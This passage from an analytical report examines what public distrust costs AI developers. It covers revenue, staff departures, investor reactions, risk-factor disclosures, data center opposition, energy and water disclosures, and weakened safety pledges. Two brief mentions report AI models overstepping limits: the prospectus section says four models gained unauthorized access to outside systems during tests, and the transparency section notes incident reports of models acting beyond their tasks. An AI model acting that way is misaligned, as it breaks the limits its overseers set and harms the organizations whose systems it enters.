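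Any such losses were too small to stop Anthropic's growth. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street* puts the company's revenue for April to June at more than $11.5 billion. At most $4.8 billion of the half-year total came from January to March, so revenue more than doubled in the first full quarter after the dispute. It might have grown more without the designation, particularly from companies that sell to the military.

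The Pentagon stopped trusting Anthropic to supply the military on the government's terms, which is different from public distrust. Anthropic's refusal to accept those terms lost it the Pentagon's business but also attracted thousands of ordinary customers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "political backlash" over its positions on safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

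### Employees

Losing 2 percent of its staff could do a frontier developer more harm than losing 2 percent of its users for a week, which it can manage without much trouble, if the employees who leave are hard to replace. Employees also have more ways to apply pressure than customers do. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

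Distrust of one AI developer can help its rivals recruit, because researchers who leave in protest often have another developer to go to. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to new products. He joined Anthropic the same month.

A company that recruits people through its reputation for safety may lose them if they come to think it can't live up to that reputation. According to the website The State of AI, Jacob Coxon, one of two former Anthropic researchers who warned about extinction in September 2026, had joined the company earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. He described its safety work as sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead.

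These cases show that a company can lose staff when its own employees distrust it, partly because of what they see at work. It isn't clear that public distrust makes anybody leave or refuse a job, though it might if an engineer gets tired of defending her employer to her friends. OpenAI could be more exposed to this than its overall ranking suggests, because its reputation is worse among Democrats and its headquarters are in San Francisco, where most people vote Democratic.

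The most useful evidence would be how often researchers turn down job offers before and after a scandal, and why. Developers have this data but rarely publish it. A distrusted company might also fill every position but have to pay more to do it, so the refusal rate alone could understate the cost.

### Investors

Anthropic's valuation rose after its fight with the government. In May 2026 the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, more than OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in March. The headline of Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) contrasts investors' bets on AI with voters' alarm about it. Investors may have noticed that people who dislike AI still pay for it, and concluded that distrust won't matter until it produces stricter laws or stops construction.

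Shares in AI companies fell sharply that autumn. On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent and ended about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction.

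Only the worry about construction has much to do with public opinion. The election also can't explain the whole decline, because the Nasdaq must have been about 7 percent below its record before that day's fall.

Economists normally estimate how much a piece of news cost a company with an event study. They calculate the "abnormal return" on its shares,

$$AR_i = R_i - (\alpha_i + \beta_i R_m)$$

where $R_i$ is the change in the company's share price that day, $R_m$ is the change in the whole market, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ describe how the share usually moves with the market. Suppose a chip company's shares usually fall 1.5 percent when the market falls 1 percent, and $\alpha_i$ is close to zero. On a day when the market falls 5.5 percent, they should fall about 8.3 percent. If they fall 10 percent, the remaining 1.7 points may be due to news about that company.

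The method works well when news affects one company and nothing else happens. On November 5, several worries affected many companies at once, and AI companies make up so much of the Nasdaq that their fall pulled down the whole index. A better test would compare companies that depend on new data centers, such as makers of chips and turbines, with companies that already own plenty. Slower construction should hurt the first group but might help the second, which could charge more for its computing power. If both groups fell equally, fear of slower construction probably wasn't the main reason.

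### What annual reports contain

Listed US companies must also describe dangers to their business, called *risk factors*, in their annual report, known as Form 10-K. In the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, 12 percent of companies included AI among their risk factors in 2023 and 58 percent did in 2024, according to CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025).

The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72 percent of big US companies reported AI risks in public disclosures in 2025, based on reports available by mid-August (*7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025)). In April 2026 it put the 2025 figure at 83 percent (PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026)), possibly because it had by then counted the rest of the year's reports. It defines AI broadly enough to include robotics and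 automation, so some of these companies may not be worried about chatbots.

In the earlier 2025 count, 38 percent of companies named a risk to their reputation, more than named any other kind of risk, and 20 percent named cybersecurity. Of the companies worried about their reputation, 45 mentioned AI projects that fail to deliver what they promised, 42 mistakes in front of customers, and 24 mishandled private data.

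Ordinary companies that use AI mostly risk their reputations through their own mistakes. An airline's chatbot might promise a passenger a refund that doesn't exist, which could hurt the airline's reputation even if the public trusted AI. The airline can switch the chatbot off, but a frontier developer can't stop selling AI, and it may also suffer from a competitor's actions.

Some companies mention hostility to the industry itself. The data center investor Stratcap Digital Infrastructure warned that "community opposition" could delay or stop its projects, according to Intelligize's *Data Centers Generate AI—and Risk—for Issuers*.

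### Why risk factors are weak evidence

Lawyers write risk factors largely to protect the company, so the rise from 12 to 83 percent doesn't mean that seven times as many companies were in danger. If a company's share price collapses, investors may sue and claim that it hid the danger, and a warning in the annual report is a good defense. *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors*, a guide for companies by the law firm White & Case, says that well-drafted risk factors play a "crucial role" in defending against allegations of fraud.

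A simple calculation shows how little danger is enough to justify a warning. If adding one costs the company $c$, and leaving it out would cost $L$ in court should the harm occur, then the warning is worth adding whenever the probability of harm $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

A paragraph warning of a danger might cost a company $10,000 in lawyers' time and awkward questions, while a lawsuit for leaving it out might cost $100 million. At those prices, the company should warn of any danger with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. A reader can't tell from the warning whether the company thinks the chance is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 5.

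Companies also copy each other's warnings. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) points out that lawyers compare their drafts with similar companies' warnings, so the warnings don't necessarily show which risks a company considers most significant. Once most banks mention AI, the lawyer for a bank that doesn't will have to explain the omission. Copying could account for a lot of the rise in AI warnings after 2023, although companies were also using more AI.

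Companies' choice of directors suggests less alarm about AI than their warnings do. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed expertise in AI rose only from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. Companies that expected serious damage from AI might have tried harder to recruit directors who understood it.

The absence of a warning isn't good evidence of safety either. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of these reports, cites earlier research which found that companies often downplayed climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators forced them to be more open. A company might warn of the same vague dangers as every competitor but leave out a specific one that would frighten its investors.

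### Anthropic's 93 pages of warnings

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risks took up 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus had 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But the section for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose computers are not generally seen as an extinction risk, had 50,400 words. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies IPOs, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

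The State of AI argues that Anthropic's warning about existential risk means more in a prospectus than in a speech. Anthropic had long benefited from naming the danger, because this set it apart from other developers, but management can be sued over a prospectus. The argument is partly right, since Anthropic would hardly have warned investors about extinction if its managers thought the idea was absurd. But investors are much more likely to sue over a danger the company left out than over one it exaggerated, so the warning doesn't show how likely management thinks extinction is.

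According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*, CNBC reported in August that Anthropic would describe the public's dislike of AI and data centers to investors as a key risk factor. Such a warning would show that Anthropic's lawyers considered the dislike worth mentioning, but not that it had harmed the company.

A prospectus is more informative when it describes events that have already happened or decisions that people outside the company will make. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. It also warned that insurers might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers have their own money at stake, so the price they charge a developer, or their refusal to cover it, would be better evidence of the danger than the developer's warning.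 Similarly, a list of contracts that Anthropic lost because customers no longer trusted it would be better evidence of what distrust costs.

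## Does disclosing energy and water use reduce opposition to data centers?

Opposition to data centers hurts AI companies in a way that outsiders can measure. People who distrust a chatbot's developer may keep using the chatbot, but residents who dislike a proposed data center can ask their county to reject it. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) estimates that by October, developers had canceled at least $260 billion in US investment that year after sustained local opposition.

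Companies have responded to opposition to data centers by publishing their energy and water use and promising to pay for the power lines and power plants they need. There is no good evidence that either has made neighbors less opposed. Most evidence about the opposition comes from the US.

### Seven in ten or half?

In March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area and about a quarter were in favor, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that ended the same month, 49 percent were opposed, 21 percent were in favor, and 30 percent chose a neutral answer.

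That neutral answer probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it. Few people with strong objections would call themselves neutral, yet 48 percent were strongly opposed in Gallup's survey and only 31 percent in Annenberg's. Gallup's question was about data centers for AI, which may have increased opposition.

When Annenberg asked again in June and July, opposition had risen 12 points to 61 percent, far more than sampling error would explain. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed over the same months. Heavy users of AI were much more positive about AI in general than people who hadn't used it in the past month, but about as opposed to a local data center (60 versus 64 percent).

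Gallup used the same wording to ask about nuclear power plants, and 53 percent opposed having one nearby. That figure has not exceeded 63 percent since 2001. Slovic's theory of dread can't easily explain why data centers are less welcome than nuclear plants. People may expect to benefit less from a data center.

### Water, bills and noise

In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centers for their reasons. Half mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned traffic or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills.

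The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed about 3,200 adults and found 65 percent opposed. "Water" and "power" were also the most common words in opponents' answers, among both Republicans and Democrats. Utility bills seem to matter more when a pollster lists them as an option, since they came first when TrueDot asked voters to choose their main worry.

Many residents also want to know who pays for new infrastructure. Fortune (2026) quotes Lorraine McAvoy as saying the cost "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility". Publishing a data center's water use might reassure someone who had imagined a much larger number, but it won't do much for a person who doesn't want the field next door developed.

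### How many projects has opposition stopped?

Several organizations count blocked projects, and their totals differ a lot. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) includes projects that were only delayed, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the next quarter. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports a narrower count by Relae, a climate services company.

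| Count | Period in 2026 | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed projects | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April–June | Blocked or delayed projects | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| Relae, in Johnson | July–September | Projects stopped by community opposition | 16 projects, up from 7 a year earlier |
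| Heatmap | July–September | Projects canceled after sustained opposition | About $130 billion |

*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) estimates $64 billion for the third quarter, half of Heatmap's figure. Heatmap thinks its figure is too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. But a project that fails after protests may have failed for another reason, such as a lack of financing or electricity. Heatmap and Data Center Watch also sell information about the opposition, so they benefit if the opposition looks important.

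Heatmap found that about half of the data center projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled, in a year when the industry's largest companies expected to invest more than $800 billion. Fortune reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026.

### What Google's 0.24 watt-hours includes

The best-known disclosure covers a single chatbot prompt. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computers running Gemini, Google's AI assistant, used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity for the median text prompt in May 2025, about as much as nine seconds of television.

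The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of this, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for busy periods used 0.02, and cooling and other overhead used another 0.02. Google deserves some credit for including all of these, because measuring only the chips in its most efficient data centers would have given 0.10. The researchers left out the energy used by model training, networks outside Google and the user's device.

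The figure of 0.24 watt-hours is a median. The researchers ranked the models by average energy per prompt and used the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. Some prompts use far more energy than this, so the average over all prompts should be higher.

Google calculates that the same prompt caused 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide emissions, after taking credit for the clean electricity it buys. At the average emissions rate of the grids where Google operates, the figure would be about 0.09 grams. The prompt also used 0.26 milliliters of water, or five drops, for cooling at the data center, not counting water used by power plants.

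In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT prompt, but didn't explain what it included. Both figures are more than a year old, and the companies have released many new models since then.

### Mistral's wider count

In July 2025, the French developer Mistral AI published a broader study, *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*. It covers the training of the company's Large 2 model, 18 months of use, and the manufacture of the hardware. Together, these emitted 20,400 tons of greenhouse gases and consumed 281,000 cubic meters of water, or about 74 million gallons.

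Mistral reports that one 400-token response, roughly 300 words, produces 1.14 grams of emissions and uses 45 milliliters of water. That is about 170 times Google's water figure, but the two figures aren't a direct comparison of efficiency because the companies used different methods. Mistral tried to count all significant upstream effects, used the local grid's emissions without credit for clean energy contracts, and measured a response of a particular length. Both companies left out users' devices.

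Mistral called its study a first approximation, partly because nobody had a reliable inventory of the environmental effects of making AI chips. Its announcement also gives no figure for electricity use, the number people quote most, so readers can't compare Mistral with Google on that measure.

### 25 megawatts and one campus

Suppose people send 2.5 billion text prompts a day, and each uses 0.24 watt-hours. The number of prompts is an assumption. The total would be

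$$2.5\times10^9 \times 0.24\ \text{Wh} = 600\ \text{MWh per day}$$

and the average load would be

$$\frac{600\ \text{MWh}}{24\ \text{h}} = 25\ \text{MW}$$

This estimate is probably too low, since it treats the median as an average. But even at twice the size, the load would be small compared with that of a large data center campus. Meta has said that Hyperion, a campus it is building in Louisiana, could eventually reach 5,000 megawatts, or 200 times as much.

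Existing sites are also much larger than 25 megawatts. Microsoft's data center in Boydton, Virginia, a town of a few hundred residents, used more than 3 million megawatt-hours in a year, according to Changemakr Asia's *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*. That is an average of about 340 megawatts and, by the article's comparison with homes, as much electricity as about 275,000 American households use.

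The per-prompt figure can help someone decide whether to feel guilty about using a chatbot, but a neighbor wants to know how much power the campus will draw on a hot afternoon, when air conditioners are running, and who will pay for the equipment needed to supply it. For example, a campus might require $500 million of new lines and substations in an area with 400,000 households. If the developer paid 60 percent and the households paid the rest, each household would owe $500 before interest, whether a prompt used 0.24 watt-hours or ten times that.

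Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily make data centers smaller. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy used by the median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, but Google's total electricity use still rose by 37 percent in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

### What the annual reports contain

Large technology companies also publish yearly totals, which better reflect their overall effect. The figures below come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Google's parent company Alphabet, New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026), and Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026).

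| | Alphabet, 2025 | Microsoft, year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 43.6 million MWh | 37.0 million MWh |
| Water consumed | 10.9 billion gallons | 2.2 billion gallons |
| Emissions from purchased energy, by local grid | 15.1 million tons | 12.0 million tons |
| The same, after credit for clean energy contracts | 2.8 million tons | 2.7 million tons |
| Total emissions, including suppliers | 18.8 million tons | 21.1 million tons |

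Alphabet's electricity use works out to an average load of about 5,000 megawatts. The imagined 25 megawatts of text prompts would be half of 1 percent of that. (Most of the rest runs other things, including search, video, cloud services and the training of models.)

The accounting method can change how much a company's emissions appear to rise. Microsoft's emissions from purchased energy rose about tenfold in a year, from 0.26 to 2.7 million tons, under the method that gives credit for energy contracts, partly because Microsoft stopped counting a weak kind of renewable energy certificate. Under the local-grid method, they rose 21 percent, which is closer to the change a power plant's neighbors would notice.

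Amazon said in June 2026 that its data centers had consumed 2.5 billion gallons of water in 2025, reportedly the first time it had published such a figure (*Amazon's data centers used 2.5 billion gallons of water last year*, 2026). It also reported using 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour. If both numbers cover the same sites, those sites used roughly 79 million megawatt-hours of electricity, about twice as much as Microsoft used. The water total excludes water used by power plants (*Amazon data centers water use*, 2026). Amazon's emissions, which include those from its delivery business, rose from 69.5 to 80.8 million tons in 2025, according to *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says* (McDonnell, 2026).

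Residents can learn little about their local water supply from national or global totals. Microsoft withdrew half of its water from areas with high water stress. Google reports in its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) that it replenished 78 percent of the fresh water it consumed, through projects in 97 watersheds, but these projects benefit only the residents of those watersheds.

Microsoft's new table of electricity and water use by location is therefore the most useful disclosure for neighbors. It covers only the data centers Microsoft owns, which account for about 43 percent of the company's electricity use, according to S&P Global (2026). The accounting firm Deloitte reviewed Microsoft's main totals but not this table. Microsoft's totals, like Alphabet's, received only a limited review, which Ernst & Young describes as substantially less thorough than a full examination.

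### Promises to pay for the grid

In early 2026 developers began promising that households wouldn't pay for their data centers. In January Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it the full cost of serving it. In February Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers and to cover any electricity price increases they caused. In March seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a pledge at the White House to supply or buy the new power they need and pay for the equipment to deliver it.

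A promise to pay for a substation is much easier to check than a promise to cover higher electricity prices, because there is an invoice for the substation. When a data center adds to demand, everyone in the region may pay a little more, and calculating the company's share requires estimating what the price would have been without the data center. That estimate depends on assumptions that the company and its neighbors could reasonably disagree about.

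These pledges are voluntary, and the White House version set no penalties. According to Newsweek, congressional Republicans tried and failed to pass a law on the same subject, the Ratepayer Protection Act.

Utility regulators can make such terms binding. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator ordered new data centers above 25 megawatts in one large utility's territory to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The order protects other customers if the utility builds to supply a data center that then closes early, but it doesn't protect them from every price increase.

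### Reporting rules and moratoriums

Since 2024 the EU has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use to a European database every year. The rules keep the figures for individual sites confidential, so the public mostly sees national totals. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much energy a model uses, but they only have to share this with regulators who request it.

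US disclosure rules vary by state. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required data centers to report their water use. A Texas law from the same year requires the largest electricity users to tell utilities about their backup generators and any duplicate requests for power elsewhere in the state. This information helps grid planners, but not residents who want to look up a nearby data center.

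Developers have also asked local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements about projects. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that some states now restrict these agreements. Residents who learn about a data center after their officials have spent months in secret talks may not trust the developer's water figures.

Many governments have gone beyond requiring disclosure and paused construction. On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on very large data centers. *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* (Randolph, 2026) reports that the moratorium lasts up to a year and covers facilities that can draw at least 50 megawatts, except those whose permit applications the state had already declared complete. A 25-megawatt data center could handle all of the imagined text prompts.

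New York will use its moratorium to work out how to measure data centers' effects on electricity, water and surrounding communities. According to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026), the order is part of a package that would require developers to contribute to grid upgrades. The state can withhold permits, so developers can't ignore the moratorium as they could a voluntary pledge. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections for data centers and ordered an audit.

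Some local governments adopt moratoriums on data centers before any developer has proposed a project. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted one for six months, and Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one through 2031 because its water supply is limited. Better reporting about a particular project could not have prevented these moratoriums.

### Why do companies publish these figures?

Researchers who study corporate reporting have two main theories of why companies disclose more than the law requires. The first is that good performers want to stand out. Suppose a company's environmental performance is worth $v$ to its reputation and disclosing it costs $c$. It should disclose if

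$$v - c > \bar v_{\text{silent}}$$

where $\bar v_{\text{silent}}$ is what outsiders assume about companies that say nothing. If people think a silent company uses a liter of water per kilowatt-hour, a company that uses 0.12 liters gains by saying so. Once the best companies have disclosed, outsiders think worse of the silent ones, which gives the next-best company a reason to publish too.

The second theory is that companies disclose to regain legitimacy after criticism. The accounting researcher Dennis Patten found that oil companies other than Exxon wrote more about the environment in their annual reports after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989. If this theory is right, a company under criticism may publish a lot without performing well, and will probably choose subjects that make it look good.

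Amazon's water figure fits both theories. The company compared its water use per kilowatt-hour favorably with its rivals', as the first predicts, but it published the figure just after Seattle adopted a one-year moratorium that some Amazon employees had pushed for, as the second predicts. Google expanded its report's section on AI's environmental benefits in a year of record emissions, which seems to fit the second theory better. But it also kept publishing the unflattering totals, perhaps because stopping after a decade of reports would look worse.

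The theories are sometimes compatible. In 2008 Peter Clarkson and colleagues found that among American companies in polluting industries, the cleaner ones disclosed more, particularly hard figures that a dirty competitor couldn't imitate. If a developer wants neighbors to believe its disclosures, it should therefore publish numbers that could embarrass it, such as a site's peak electricity demand, and let someone else check them.

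### Has any of this changed local opinion?

No published study seems to have measured local opinion before and after a company disclosed a data center's energy and water use, or compared similar towns with and without that information. National opposition rose by 12 points in Annenberg's surveys between late winter and early summer, after Microsoft and Anthropic had made their pledges and while Amazon and Google were publishing new figures. But few people read environmental reports, and opposition might have risen even more without the pledges.

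Ohio's experience is also only suggestive. Its payment rule was in force for over a year before the midterms, and data centers still became a major issue in the state's Senate race. But the rule covers only one utility, and many voters may never have heard of it.

The closest thing to evidence about payments comes from the University of Virginia survey. Researchers asked people who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate for all residents, funded by the developer, would have to be for them to say they supported the project. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent either wanted more than $1 million or rejected every lower amount they were offered.

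The researchers calculate that paying $10,000 to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million, or 12 percent of the $2 billion that Google proposed to spend on a data center in Hermantown, Minnesota. About 83 percent of respondents were non-supporters, so winning over half of them would raise support from roughly 17 to 59 percent.

The dollar figures in the survey don't reliably show what people would accept in practice, because nobody received any money. People who think they are negotiating tend to name a high figure, while others might accept a rebate in a survey and then protest when the generators start running. Someone who says they would support the data center for $10,000 also doesn't necessarily believe it is good for the town.

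A developer could test fairly cheaply whether disclosure reduces opposition. Before a public hearing, it could send a random half of nearby households the site's expected peak power demand, its summer water use and the signed terms for grid costs, then have an independent pollster survey both halves. Disclosure might increase opposition, since some residents would learn that the data center was larger than they had thought.

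## Do safety commitments and transparency earn public trust?

No instrument measures the safety of an AI model the way a meter measures a data center's water use, so people who worry about AI mostly have to rely on what developers tell them. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 US adults, 89 percent supported making AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. (The question had no neutral answer, so some of them may not have cared much.) But many doubted the motives of the companies that would publish those results. Forty-three percent thought that the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry mainly served the companies, and only 9 percent thought they mainly protected the public.

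### What developers publish

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The rules are usually conditional. For example, if a model becomes able to help someone make a biological weapon, the developer must protect the model better against theft and add filters that block dangerous answers.

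A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, behavior and safeguards. System cards sometimes contain awkward admissions. According to Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026), the cards for two of its Claude models said it was getting harder to rule out that they had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Readers learn that Anthropic had doubts, but they still have to trust its conclusion that the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

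In the summer of 2026, several developers published incident reports disclosing that their models had acted beyond their tasks. But companies that make or use AI seem slow to update the risks they disclose to investors after an incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the official filings of the listed companies involved. In 1,049 cases, the company hadn't disclosed that type of risk before the incident, and it added the risk to its next filing in only 99 of those cases. When companies did disclose the risk of an AI system behaving unsafely, they mostly described the harm to themselves, such as fines and lost revenue, and didn't mention the people who might be hurt. This partly reflects the purpose of the filings, which investors read to find out what they could lose.

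An outside audit could make all of these documents more believable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that the public increasingly suspects companies of "safety-washing", or making weak safety efforts look strong, and that auditors could check the claims. It adds that a good audit could help a company defend itself in court. That gives a developer a reason to hire an auditor even if the public never hears about the audit, but also a reason to choose a lenient one. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) favors independent certification but acknowledges that the industry could capture the certifiers. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by December 31, and those auditors will face the same problem if they depend on developers for repeat business.

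### Two report cards

The best-known measure of AI companies' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. It scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they name their main sources of training data. The researchers ask each company for a report, search for the information themselves if it doesn't send one, and let companies respond to their scores before publication.

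*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14.

Scores fell partly because the index changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators, set stricter standards for several of them, and scored some secretive companies for the first time. But most companies that appeared in both years lost points, and by very different amounts. Amazon lost 2 points and Anthropic 5, compared with 14 for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral, so the new indicators probably aren't the whole explanation. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed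 how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, customers and investors aren't rewarding them much for openness.

The second report card covers safety practices as well as openness. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. These are the overall grades and three of the six subjects, from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summary:

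| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F |
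| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D− | F |

OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C in half a year, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, so the change was smaller than the letters suggest. Every company scored higher on sharing information than on existential safety. A developer can describe its tests fully and still have no convincing plan for controlling a model much more capable than today's.

The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and some of its reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much they disagreed. A more sympathetic panel might have given every company higher grades. The panel's views are less likely to explain the ranking, since Mistral and xAI also finished near the bottom of the Stanford index.

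Companies haven't fully kept their earlier promises to disclose information. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the commitments they made from 2023 onward. They averaged 64 percent on public reporting, with scores ranging from 14 percent for Apple to 100 percent for Anthropic. Only 5 of the 16 got credit for reporting safety evaluations.

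Developers publish more about dangerous capabilities than they did in 2023, and the law now requires some of this disclosure. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a new framework in May to show how it complies with Californian and European law. But developers have become more secretive about training data and computing power, which competitors would also like to know about. The Stanford scores are from before California's law took effect, so they don't reflect any changes it has made.

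### Promises that developers weakened

In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its safety framework. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to a new provision under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also promised to publish new reports on its safeguards, and would adjust its requirements only if doing so didn't increase overall risk. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the risk had increased.

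Anthropic went further on February 24, 2026, when it dropped its old framework's implied commitment to stop developing and releasing models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It also argued in the policy that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead.

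Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about the change but came to see it more favorably. They think it is better to admit that a promise is unrealistic than to leave it in place and break it later. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced an expensive pause. Since the policy's second version, in October 2024, a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. But the company hadn't corrected people who thought the promise was firm.

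thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The company grades its own progress on the goals. The policy requires outside review of the risk reports only in certain circumstances, though since April a trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review.

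The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have replaced it. Promises conditional on competitors' behavior are fragile because one careless developer can release all the others. If OpenAI may relax its rules when xAI does, and Google may relax its rules when OpenAI does, then a decision by xAI could lead both to weaken their safeguards.

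The general public doesn't seem to have punished Anthropic for the change. Three days later, the company's dispute with the Pentagon peaked, and downloads of Claude roughly doubled over two days. Most of the new users had probably never heard of the policy. The people who lost trust were researchers, campaigners and other close observers, some of whom Anthropic may want to hire.

On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, so the lack of a promise didn't stop it from acting. But outsiders couldn't have predicted the pause from the policy, and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

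### When does it pay to be safe?

A simple model shows why a company that cares only about money might still spend some of it on safety. Suppose a round of safety testing costs $C$. If the developer skips the testing, there is a probability $p$ that the public finds out, and the developer then loses $L$ in sales, staff and fines. It should pay for the testing if

$$C < pL$$

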